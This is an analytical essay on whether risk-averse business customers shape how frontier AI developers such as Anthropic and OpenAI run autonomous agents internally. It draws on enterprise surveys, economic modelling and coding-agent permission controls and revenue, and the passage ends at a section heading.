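# Does cautious business demand limit how AI developers use autonomous agents themselves?

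## The question and the steps in the argument

AI companies increasingly sell agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of their customers are regulated buyers, organisations in sectors such as banking, insurance and health care that have legal duties about their decisions. A bank may have to explain why it refused a loan, and a hospital is responsible for a wrong dose whether a nurse or a machine calculated it. These buyers often want bounded AI, which works only on set tasks, with set permissions, or with a person approving certain steps.

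It is less clear whether that preference changes anything at the developers. They also use agents for their own work, and some researchers think the gravest dangers could start there. If cautious buyers shape what developers build and how they run it, ordinary commerce already gives some protection against catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm, including loss of human control over AI and mass-casualty misuse. If buyers have no such influence, a bank's caution protects little beyond the bank and its customers.

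### One model in two places

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or checking its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes it from capability, which is how well the agent does the work, and treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can change without changing the model.

Permission settings are the usual way to vary an agent's autonomy. These controls, in the software around the model, determine which actions the agent may take and which need approval. For example, Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that Claude Code, its agent for programmers, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. A user can instead confine it to a sandbox, an isolated space where its tools can do little damage, or switch off all approval prompts with a single flag. The model can be the same in all these cases.

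Suppose a bank puts a frontier model behind its help line. A customer asks whether she can repay a loan early. The model may look up her account and draft an answer, but it cannot alter the loan, and if it proposes waiving a fee, a member of staff must approve that first. That evening, at the company that made the model, an engineer asks the same model to speed up a slow piece of training software and goes home. Overnight the model reads the code, rewrites parts of it, runs the tests, and tries again when they fail, with nobody approving any of these steps until morning.

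The engineer's use is internal deployment, which means a developer's use of its own AI, often unreleased, for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same words and adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development. Because the software in the example trains the next model, the night's work is also research automation, the use of AI to build and improve AI.

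### The hopeful argument

The case for thinking that the bank's rules matter to the engineer's night run has four steps.

1. Cautious buyers restrict the agents they use.
2. Those restrictions affect what developers can sell, and to whom.
3. Sales affect what developers train their models to do.
4. What developers train affects how they use agents themselves.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contains the best-known argument of this kind, though it is about AI in the whole economy rather than how developers behave. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control of AI, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is the self-driving car. Waymo deployed conservatively and leads the field,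 while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit were less careful and dropped out of the market. They think that safety helped to cause these results. But they also say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind, so Cruise lost its market partly because a regulator acted after the accidents. The example is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that pressure from buyers is enough on its own.

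They also give a contrary example. Social media companies arguably neglected safety and prospered anyway, partly because it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular feed, whereas a car crash is easy to trace to the car. On this view, caution disciplines a company when outsiders can see a failure and tell which company was responsible.

For the middle of the chain, where a buyer's caution turns into a developer's spending, there is a mathematical model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, imagines one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee, adds safety training of its own, and finally competes for customers. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firms money in fines and reputation.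 They cost the provider nothing directly. A firm's cost per unit of output is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive imperfect training is, *N* is the effective amount of safety data, and β is how quickly more data helps. When the provider adds to *N*, every firm's cost falls, each firm gains more from having the model, and bargaining passes part of that gain back to the provider in the fee. A developer can therefore profit from its customers' caution without ever suffering for an accident itself.

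Because the provider collects only part of the value of its safety work, it may not do work that would be worthwhile overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one buyer, a flat fee, and a provider whose bargaining power is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety work that saves the buyer £1 million lets the provider charge about £400,000 more. If the work costs £500,000, it benefits the two of them together, but the provider will not do it. Tsoy finds more generally that the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry. He restricts the model to everyday errors that shrink predictably with more data, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model therefore supports the claim that buyers' caution has a weakened effect on a developer's training budget, for the kind of failure that buyers notice.

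Executives at Anthropic make a simpler version of the argument about their own company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that selling to businesses aligns the company's incentives on safety with its customers', whereas consumer companies drift towards advertising and so towards products that hold attention. Daniela Amodei, its president, said in an interview published by McDowell (2026) that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are risk averse, and that until recently safety and commerce were entirely in line. But she added that capabilities now advance so fast that a tension has appeared, because customers want a new model before the company is confident that it is safe to release. This tension complicates the hopeful argument. Both executives have a product to sell, so their account is better evidence of how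 the company explains itself than of how it behaves.

### The developer as its own customer

The opposing claim is that cautious business demand does not limit how developers use agents themselves, because a developer is its own customer. In Tsoy's equations, the provider's profit is the fees it collects minus the cost of running the model and its spending on safety. The equations omit the model's value to the provider's own staff. That is a reasonable simplification for a company that only sells AI, but for one that uses AI to build AI, the missing term may be the largest, and a bank's actions cannot reduce it.

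Stix and colleagues explain why it might be so large. AI researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable at a frontier developer, so a system that can do some of their work is worth more inside the company than almost anywhere else. These gains also compound, because the developer furthest ahead has the best system to help with its research, which helps it get further ahead. Stix and colleagues also argue that developers may come to cut back outside release for competitive reasons and keep their best systems to themselves, in which case outside buyers would not have access to the models that matter most.

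According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such periods, the model has no buyers whose caution could limit its use. Kahn's article, which reports Amodei's remarks on incentives, also includes a contrasting remark from Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer. He said the company makes tailored products only if they help to solve a hard part of general intelligence or speed up progress towards superhuman AI, and that Claude Code qualified because it offered the prospect of models writing code for future models. On that account, the developer's own needs help to decide what it sells. This is the reverse of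 the hopeful argument, in which buyers' demand limits how the developer uses agents itself.

A defender of the hopeful argument can reply that the developer is itself a customer with a great deal to lose, since an agent that deletes a training run or leaks the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) hurts the developer first. This reply is somewhat persuasive for visible and costly mistakes, but less so for risks that fall mostly on outsiders. Anyone who makes it also concedes the main point, because the caution would be the developer's own and would not come from banks.

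### What would support each step, and what would count against it

**Buyers restrict agents.** This step gains support if regulated buyers give an agent narrower permissions than other buyers give the same agent, and keep them narrow as they gain experience. It loses support if buyers loosen the limits within months, or if the limits have little effect because staff approve whatever the agent proposes. Records of use are better evidence than surveys, which show how cautious buyers say they are. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, analysed millions of interactions to see how much autonomy people grant.

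**Restrictions affect sales.** Evidence for this step would be a buyer that chooses a supplier for its controls, pays more for them, or refuses to buy until they exist. Evidence against it would be a buyer that gets all the restriction it wants by changing a setting and keeps buying the same model in the same quantity. The second case is quite possible because autonomy is separable from capability, and the customer's caution would then have little effect on the developer.

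How customers pay also matters, because much business income is consumption-based revenue, which depends on how much customers use the model. When the bank's agent stops to wait for an approval, the developer earns nothing from it until it resumes. The developer can recover the lost income by making agents that deserve more trust or by persuading the buyer to remove the approvals. In both cases the buyer's restrictions affect sales, but only the first response supports the rest of the argument.

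**Sales affect training.** Supporting evidence would be a developer that changes what it rewards in training, or holds a model back, because regulated buyers demand it, and gives up some speed or capability by doing so. The sacrifice matters because a company can have several reasons for the same safety work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists reputation with customers, regulation and usefulness among those reasons. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model towards answers that people prefer. This began as a safety technique and turned out to make the product more useful, so a developer's use of it reveals little about whether the developer would give up safety or usefulness if the two conflicted.

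It would count against this step if a developer satisfied cautious buyers entirely with settings, filters and contract terms while its training went on as before. It would also count against the step if a developer trained hard for long unattended work because other customers, above all software companies, pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reason to doubt the step, since companies have less incentive to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and testing for longer risks losing market share to a less careful rival. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei has spoken of an "incredible amount of commercial pressure" on Anthropic.

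**Training affects the developer's own use.** This step would be supported if a developer ran its internal agents under the same limits as the ones it sells, or delayed an internal use over a weakness that its customers care about. Internal agents with wider permissions and fewer safeguards than the versions on sale would be evidence against it. Kwon and Casper describe possible examples of these looser internal arrangements, namely "helpful-only" models, which a developer builds to comply with any request, and agents with write access to experimental code or permission to launch training runs.

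The step could also hold only in part. A habit trained into a model, such as stopping before it deletes files, is present wherever the model is used, including in the engineer's night run, unless the developer uses a version without that training. The bank's approval screen, however, applies only at the bank. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for agents, includes the rule that an assessment of what an agent can do informs, but does not determine, how much autonomy an organisation allows it. A developer might therefore train more careful models because of its customers and then let them run unsupervised for longer because they are more careful.

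The hopeful argument needs all four steps. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a 24 per cent chance. The steps are surely not independent, and each can hold to a degree, so the figure only illustrates that an argument with many steps can be much less likely to hold than any single step. Even if a step fails, buyers' caution may still lower risk in some way that does not involve the developer's training.

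### Comparison in place of an experiment

In a proper test, researchers would assign cautious customers to half of a few dozen similar developers and careless customers to the other half, then compare the developers' internal permission settings two years later. Nobody can do this, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and developers and customers choose each other. Researchers can only compare developers that earn their money in different ways, or one developer before and after a change, such as a turn towards business sales or a serious incident.

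Both comparisons can mislead. Developers differ in more than their customers, and what looks like cause and effect may have a common cause. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly over safety, and Amodei told Kahn that at the start they had no idea how the company would make money. If Anthropic proves careful with its own agents, its founders' views could explain both that care and its appeal to banks. A before-and-after comparison avoids this problem, but other things change over the same period. Models improve from month to month, which gives every developer more reason to use them internally. The law has also changed. According to Kwon and Casper, the European Union's duties for general-purpose AI began in August 2025, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was signed the following month. Maheshwari and colleagues note that both regimes cover risks from internal use. A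 developer that tightened its internal rules that autumn might have been responding to these laws rather than to its customers.

The evidence is also uneven, because outsiders know about internal use mostly from what developers choose to publish. A company that reports its agents' misbehaviour in detail can look more reckless than one that reports nothing. A developer's silence about its internal agents is therefore weak evidence either way, and a company's embarrassing disclosures about itself deserve more weight than its reassuring ones.

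## How far cautious buyers restrict agents

Most of the evidence on whether buyers restrict agents comes from surveys, many of them paid for by companies that sell AI software or services. In July 2025 Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, a commercial research unit of the magazine's publisher, surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey. According to a Fortune article on the results (Lichtenberg 2025, *HBR*), 6 per cent of companies fully trusted agents to run their core business processes autonomously. Another 43 per cent trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 per cent kept them to supervised uses or to processes outside the core.

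The 6 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much companies use agents, because it counts only those that fully trust agents to do their most important work unsupervised. A company could meet none of these conditions and still use agents heavily. In the same survey, 72 per cent said the benefits of agents outweighed the risks, while only 12 per cent said their risk and governance controls were fully in place. Some of the caution therefore looks temporary, because companies that hold back for lack of controls may use agents more freely once they have them.

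### What has changed since July 2025

McKinsey gives the best measure of change because it asked about agents in June and July 2025, almost the same weeks as the Harvard survey, and again in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of respondents whose company was scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 per cent at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and stayed at about 22 per cent at smaller ones. The 2026 survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36 per cent of them at the larger companies, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

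Other measures moved more slowly. Confluent, which sells software for moving data in real time, surveyed 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries. Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026) reported that 32 per cent had agents in live use rather than in trials, up from 29 per cent a year earlier.

The US Census Bureau asks a broader question, about whether firms use AI at all. In September 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that use was starting to decline among large firms on the Bureau's figures. The decline did not become general. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on an unchanged Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). This measure counts a firm with one chatbot the same as a firm with hundreds of agents, so it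 doesn't show how much freedom agents have. McKinsey's figures have a milder form of this weakness, because "scaling" describes how widely a company uses agents but not how closely people check them.

### What the limits look like in practice

*Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, produced by the analyst firm HFS Research with the IT services company Infosys, surveyed 505 decision makers at companies on the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Only 12 per cent were comfortable letting agents use sensitive data broadly. Another 53 per cent allowed access for particular uses under clear rules, 26 per cent gave limited access with strict oversight, and 8 per cent actively restricted it.

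HFS Research also says that the most advanced agents at 60 per cent of companies do only simple, rules-based work. The 60 per cent is made up of 29 per cent whose agent carries out one task, such as sending a reminder, and 31 per cent whose agent handles several steps, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval. Processing invoices is a fair amount of responsibility for work described as simple, so the 60 per cent figure probably overstates how tightly these companies restrict their agents.

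Academic work agrees with HFS Research on the main question. Researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford, IBM, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and elsewhere surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that run agents. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* reports that about 68 per cent of the agents in production took fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. These figures measure how companies set up their agents, not how they feel about them. The researchers also found that roughly 70 per cent of teams used off-the-shelf models without further training and focused on writing instructions for them. Most of these buyers therefore limit their agents without changing the model itself.

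People also still verified about seven in ten of agents' decisions, according to a survey of 919 senior leaders by Dynatrace, which sells IT monitoring software. The survey was reported in ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage*.

But many companies that want limits have not built them. For a January 2026 report, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries who were directly involved in their organisation's AI programme. Only 21 per cent said they had a mature governance model for agents, which Deloitte describes as including clear boundaries between the decisions an agent can make alone and those that need a person's approval, along with monitoring and records of what the agent did. Yet 74 per cent expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. A company without a mature model may have cautious policies but still give agents wide freedom in practice,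 because nobody has yet decided where the boundaries are.

### Permission with conditions

Companies appear much more willing to give agents autonomy when surveyed on what they would allow rather than what they trust. Caylent, a consultancy that works with Amazon's cloud, had the polling company Censuswide survey 200 senior leaders at US and Canadian organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reported that 59.5 per cent already ran agents autonomously in production, and that 98 per cent would let agents make production changes on their own with the right safeguards.

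Those figures cover engineering and cloud operations, where a company can test a change and often reverse it. Caylent's list of safeguards includes approval gates, so some of the 98 per cent may have had in mind an agent that still waits for a person's approval. Leaders were much more guarded when Caylent asked how agents should respond to an incident such as a failing system. Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* reports that 30.5 per cent wanted the agent to raise an alert and leave the decision to a person, 23.5 per cent wanted it to attempt a fix that a person could override, and 8.5 per cent wanted it to handle everything, with people reviewing the incident afterwards.

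VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that business buyers are cautious. In June 2026 the technology news site asked 157 people at organisations with 100 or more employees whether they would let an agent release a code or system change based on automated tests, without human validation. About two-thirds (66 per cent) either allowed this or were working towards it, but only 34 per cent already allowed it, and only for low-risk agents. Another 33 per cent were building systems to permit it within a year, and 22 per cent ruled it out for the foreseeable future.

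Even so, bad experience seems to deter these companies surprisingly little. Half had released an agent or AI feature in the past year that passed their internal tests and then failed in front of a customer, and only 5 per cent said they fully trusted automated testing. Renascence reported that a smaller VentureBeat survey of 108 enterprises in July found almost the same failure rate, 49 per cent. In the June survey, 26 per cent named human review as the area where their spending on agent reliability would grow most, compared with 16 per cent for automated testing.

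VentureBeat's data cannot support its further claim that the results overturn the assumption that large, regulated organisations keep people in the loop longest. Of the 57 respondents from companies with at least 2,500 employees, 70 per cent allowed or were building towards release without review, against 64 per cent of the 100 respondents from smaller companies. Even if VentureBeat had drawn these people at random, which it did not, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points, so a six-point gap is not evidence of a difference in either direction. Comparing companies by size also doesn't test the effect of regulation, and health care and life sciences together made up 12 per cent of the sample, or about 19 people.

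### Why trust and use come apart

A company can use an agent it does not trust, as long as the agent's mistakes do little harm or a person catches them. Express Computer's *86% of enterprises have deployed AI agents; but just 34% trust them* reports a survey of 409 senior IT decision makers that Forrester Consulting conducted for Boomi, which sells software for connecting business systems. Some of that gap may be recklessness. Among the quarter of companies with the weakest controls, 77 per cent were moving agents into production anyway.

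Question wording explains some of the rest. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reported that 90 per cent of 1,000 IT decision makers surveyed in July and August 2026 trusted, or would trust, the work and outputs of agents. That figure can include people who have never used an agent, and it is easier to trust finished work that somebody can read than an action that has already happened.

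The meaning of "agent" varies just as much. ChapsVision, another software vendor, surveyed 740 leaders at very large companies for *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), and 51 per cent said they had agents in live production. Under ChapsVision's own stricter definition, the share was 10 per cent (ChapsVision, 2026). Databricks, a data company, counted only systems that complete several steps without human intervention. It found a share of 19 per cent in data on more than 20,000 organisations, as reported in AI Tech & Business' *Databricks*. Because definitions differ this much, a rise or fall between two different surveys is very weak evidence of a change in use.

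Sponsors have an interest in the answers as well. Confluent sells data infrastructure, and its survey found that data problems were holding agents back. Boomi sells integration software, and its survey found that integration separated the companies that trusted their agents from those that did not. Caylent helps companies set up cloud systems, and its report concluded that companies were waiting for better control systems. A sponsor can influence a survey without inventing numbers or meaning to mislead, by choosing which obstacles to ask about and which result to put in the headline. The bias can run in either direction, because vendors gain from showing that buyers are keen on agents and also from showing that buyers are nervous about something the vendor can fix. The academic count of steps is more reliable in this respect, although its respondents were not a random sample either.

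### Regulated buyers

Most of these surveys cover large companies in general, not just those in heavily regulated industries such as banking. The closest figures on regulated decisions come from *Bounded Autonomy* by G2, a publisher of software reviews, which interviewed 303 business professionals in technology, finance, health care, manufacturing and retail. For regulated and safety-critical decisions, 67 per cent allowed AI only to assist, with a person approving the result, and 29 per cent wanted an outright ban on autonomous decisions. These limits are much stricter than those in any of the general surveys.

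The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. G2 used AI to analyse the transcripts, and its report puts the share naming risk and liability as the main limit on autonomy at 54 per cent in one place and 66 per cent in another. G2 also wrote the report partly as sales advice for software companies. The answers are about regulated work, which many kinds of company do, rather than regulated companies.

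Regulated companies are using agents. In the academic study, finance and banking accounted for just under 40 per cent of the agents in production and technology for around 25 per cent, though a bank's involvement in the research may have brought in more respondents from finance. HFS Research found that in health care and insurance, the most common use was monitoring and reporting on operations, at 31 and 26 per cent. In financial services, it was financial markets and trading, at 24 per cent. HFS Research describes the leading uses across sectors as bounded work that needs little delegated authority.

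McKinsey's figures by sector suggest that the caution does not extend far to software work. In health care, 39 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying software because it could build it with coding agents, compared with 36 per cent in financial institutions and 32 per cent overall. The share in insurance was much lower, at 19 per cent, but the samples were small, with only 40 respondents in insurance and 47 in health care. Financial institutions, insurers and drug companies were also the most likely to expect their AI spending to rise in the coming year.

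A hypothetical bank could truthfully give all these answers. It has two agents. One tests changes to the software behind the staff intranet and releases them overnight if the tests pass. The other reads loan applications and drafts decisions, and a credit officer must sign each one. The bank would tell Harvard's researchers that it does not fully trust agents with core processes, and VentureBeat that it allows release without human review for low-risk agents. It would tell G2 that AI may only assist with regulated decisions, and Caylent that it runs agents autonomously in production.

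If the bank extends the first agent to fifty more internal systems and leaves the loan rule unchanged, it buys far more autonomous work while remaining just as cautious about lending. Its legal duties concern decisions about customers, and much of its software use is several steps removed from any such decision. This matters for the hopeful argument because it means the strictest restrictions may apply to only a modest part of what a regulated buyer pays for.

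Audit requirements may restrict agents somewhat further. ITPro's *'Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it'* reported Forrester's argument that every autonomous action has to be logged and defensible to an auditor, and that this currently costs too much. It named finance and health care as heavily regulated examples. That cost slows companies down even if they trust the agent. It should fall as logging software improves, which would loosen the restriction without any change in the law or in attitudes. AI developers have less need to wait for that. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* notes that OpenAI had already run an internal software workflow with minimal intervention for months.

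It is harder to tell whether regulated buyers will keep their limits as they gain experience. The leaders in Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) expect limits to loosen in general, with 61 per cent expecting most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people in an oversight role. HFS Research found that 59 per cent of the most advanced companies were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, against 7 per cent of the least advanced. It also counts comfort with autonomous decisions among the marks of an advanced company, so this gap is partly built into the definition and does not by itself show that experience builds trust. Legal and regulatory constraints ranked ninth out of ten barriers across the whole sample but second among the most advanced companies, which number only about 30. If that holds in larger samples, regulation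 does little to slow a company's first agents and starts to matter when the company wants to give them more authority.

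## Claude Code and Codex: what businesses pay for and where they set limits

A bank that keeps tight limits on lending decisions may set much looser ones for the agents that write its software. Software engineering is also the largest use of agents. In early 2026 Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a command or editing a file) on the interface that other companies use to build on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting actions exaggerates the lead, because coding takes many small steps, but the gap is very wide.

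Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two of the best-known coding agents, are a good test of the hopeful argument that cautious business demand limits how AI developers use agents themselves. Businesses that want bounded AI elsewhere pay for these agents, and both companies also use them to build their own products.

### Reading, editing, testing and repeating

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it gives the model a goal and a list of tools, carries out the action the model chooses, and returns the result so the model can choose the next one.

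Suppose a bank's savings statements are sometimes a penny out. A programmer describes the problem to the agent, which searches the bank's program files for the code that calculates interest. It writes a small test that reproduces the error, changes the rounding rule, and runs all the program's existing tests. Two fail because another file relied on the old rounding. The agent reads the error messages, edits that file and runs the tests again. When they all pass, it saves the change for the programmer to review.

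Anthropic describes the same stages in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. For Claude Code, the prospectus lists "writing, planning, editing, testing, debugging, and committing code", as quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

Errors in this kind of work are easy to find. Tests take seconds or minutes, and a non-expert can see when one has failed. Version control shows which lines changed and can restore the old ones, and changes don't reach the bank's customers until the new version goes live. Anthropic suggests that this is why people may trust agents with software sooner than with law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. If an agent wrongly advises against a loan, the bank may never find out, because it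 cannot see whether a customer it turned away would have repaid.

As a rough calculation, suppose an agent gets a task right 80 per cent of the time. Without tests, 20 per cent of its answers are wrong and nobody knows which ones. If tests catch every failure and the agent tries again, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Real tests help less than this, because an agent tends to repeat its own mistakes and a change can pass every test and still open a security hole.

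Coding is also convenient to train on because tests can check the results automatically. A developer can give a model many thousands of programming tasks and reward it whenever the tests pass. Anthropic focused on coding early, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* says this focus helped attract its business customers. By that account, Anthropic chose what to train for before most of those customers arrived.

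### Why paying by use rewards long runs

Anthropic charges most business customers for the tokens they use, a token being a piece of text about as long as a short word. A coding agent uses a great many of them, because at every step the model has to take in the goal, the files and the results so far before it can choose the next action. If each step adds 2,000 tokens of new material, a run of *n* steps takes in

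2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Ten steps come to 110,000 tokens and a hundred steps to about 10.1 million, roughly 92 times as much text for ten times as many steps. The bill rises less steeply, since developers charge much less for text the model has recently processed and agents shorten their old notes as they go. A long run is still worth far more to the developer than a short one.

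Approval prompts limit how long agents run and how many a programmer can run at once. In an invented example, an agent uses $3 of model time for each hour it works. A programmer who approves every command can follow one agent, which works for perhaps three hours of the day and spends the rest waiting, so the AI developer earns $9. If the same programmer runs four agents unattended for ten hours each, with the same model and price, the AI developer earns $120.

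A flat subscription reverses the incentive, because every extra hour then uses the developer's computing power without bringing in more revenue. But subscriptions, including both company and individual plans, supplied only about 20 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Payment by use supplied about 80 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese financial news article about its prospectus.

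Extra use is worth selling only if it brings in more than it costs to provide. Sacra, an investor-research site, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. That spending covers more than serving customers, so the ratio is not a profit margin, but it suggests that Anthropic was not losing money on each token it sold.

Customers do resist the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand and the client is anonymous, so it shows little about how common such accidents are. But a company worried about its bill may well set a spending cap, which would stop an unattended run just as a safety rule would.

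Anthropic's answer to this kind of complaint is a cheaper model. Rijo reports that, according to the company's prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. A customer would have to buy about two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before. Lower costs encourage customers to give agents more tasks, so pressure over cost probably increases the amount of work agents do unattended.

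### What businesses spend

Press reports describe the prospectus's figures on heavy users of Claude Code in different ways, and 华尔街见闻 gives the clearest version. In the third quarter of 2026, people on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 per cent of Enterprise users with Claude Code cost about 20 times as much, or less than $1,500 a month each.

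*Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the same comparison is between customers, meaning whole companies. That cannot be right if the $75 is also correct, since a large organisation would hardly pay less than $75 a month for all its staff. Rijo also gives the $75 as a figure for users.

The comparison sets the heaviest spenders in one group against the average of another, so it is easy to read too much into it. If, for example, the top 5 per cent of Claude Code users spent $1,500 a month and the other 95 per cent spent $150, the average Claude Code user would spend about $218, roughly three times as much as a colleague who does not code. Anthropic's figure shows that a small group spends a great deal, but not what a typical programmer spends.

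It also isn't direct evidence about permissions, since somebody could reach $1,500 while approving every step. But it does show where a developer is likely to focus commercially. If a bank has 1,000 office staff on Claude Enterprise and 50 programmers who use Claude Code heavily, the programmers bring Anthropic about as much revenue as the office staff. The bank's caution about lending would hardly affect the programmers' spending. This comparison leaves out any agents the bank builds itself on Anthropic's platform, which could include the one that drafts loan decisions.

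By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to 华尔街见闻. More than half of the 2026 group used both Anthropic's platform and its applications, such as Claude Code, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025, IT之家 reports. Five customers together supplied around a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If customers' wishes affect training, those five probably matter more than even a large number of cautious regional banks.

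Sales of Claude Code itself are harder to establish because the revenue accounts divide income by how customers pay, not by product. The available figure is run-rate revenue, which scales recent income up to a full year and can differ considerably from the income a company books. Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude Code had passed a run rate of $1 billion about six months after its release, according to *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* on the Russian business site vc.ru. Claude Code's users by then included Netflix, Spotify and the accounting firm KPMG.

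PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors written before the public filing, puts Claude Code's run rate at $2.5 billion and its share of the market for coding tools in large companies at 54 per cent. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, a much weaker source, dates the $2.5 billion to February 2026, when Anthropic's total run rate was $14 billion. If both numbers are right, Claude Code made up about 18 per cent of Anthropic's sales then. Coding as a whole must have made up more, because other companies also pay by use for the Anthropic models behind their own coding tools.

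These estimates vary in reliability. The figures for large accounts and heavy users are the most reliable because they come from a prospectus, and a company can be sued over false statements in one. The $1 billion figure is the company's own announcement. The 54 per cent is an investor-side figure for a market with no agreed definition, and it would leave Codex and all other coding tools with 46 per cent combined. Axios reports, using data compiled by the payments company Ramp, that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026. That count covers customers for all products, so it is only a rough guide to how Codex compares with Claude Code.

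### Prompts, modes, rules and sandboxes

Most of the controls businesses can use to limit a coding agent are in the software that carries out the model's actions. If the agent fixing the bank's interest calculation tries to delete an old table from a test database, the settings determine what happens next.

Claude Code's default approval prompts let the programmer stop the deletion, but they interrupt so often that people may stop reading them. Programmers can usually see fewer prompts by approving a class of commands in advance, such as those that run tests.

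Automatic modes take the person out of some or all of these decisions. A mild one accepts file edits but still asks about other commands. Claude Code's auto mode passes decisions to a second AI model, which tries to block actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The most permissive mode removes the prompts altogether, so the agent would delete the table without asking anyone.

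A company's administrators can set rules for how its programmers use the agent. The bank's IT department can forbid certain commands, keep the agent out of folders that hold customer records, or stop all employees from using the mode that runs without prompts. These rules are the closest equivalent in coding to the bank's rule that an officer must sign each loan decision, because the person doing the work cannot switch them off.

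Sandboxes, by contrast, limit the agent without anyone having to judge its actions. A sandbox might let the agent change files in only one project folder and block its access to the internet. If the database is outside the sandbox, the delete command fails even if someone approved it. This makes long unattended runs more acceptable, and a cautious company may use a sandbox to give the agent more freedom inside it. Codex has separate settings for what the agent can do (only read, write within the project, or have full access) and when it must ask for approval.

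None of these controls changes the model's weights. The bank's agent and a start-up's agent can use the same weights, even though the bank's software checks each reply against a long list of rules and the start-up's software simply carries it out. The settings can affect the model's behavior, since its input may include a notice that it is in a restricted mode, but Anthropic would not have to retrain the model if the bank tightened or dropped its rules.

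This separation also applies to the developer. Anthropic says in the prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, that the components it sells to customers are "the same ones we use to build our own applications", so its own staff can choose looser settings on the same kind of agent. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

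### How people use the settings

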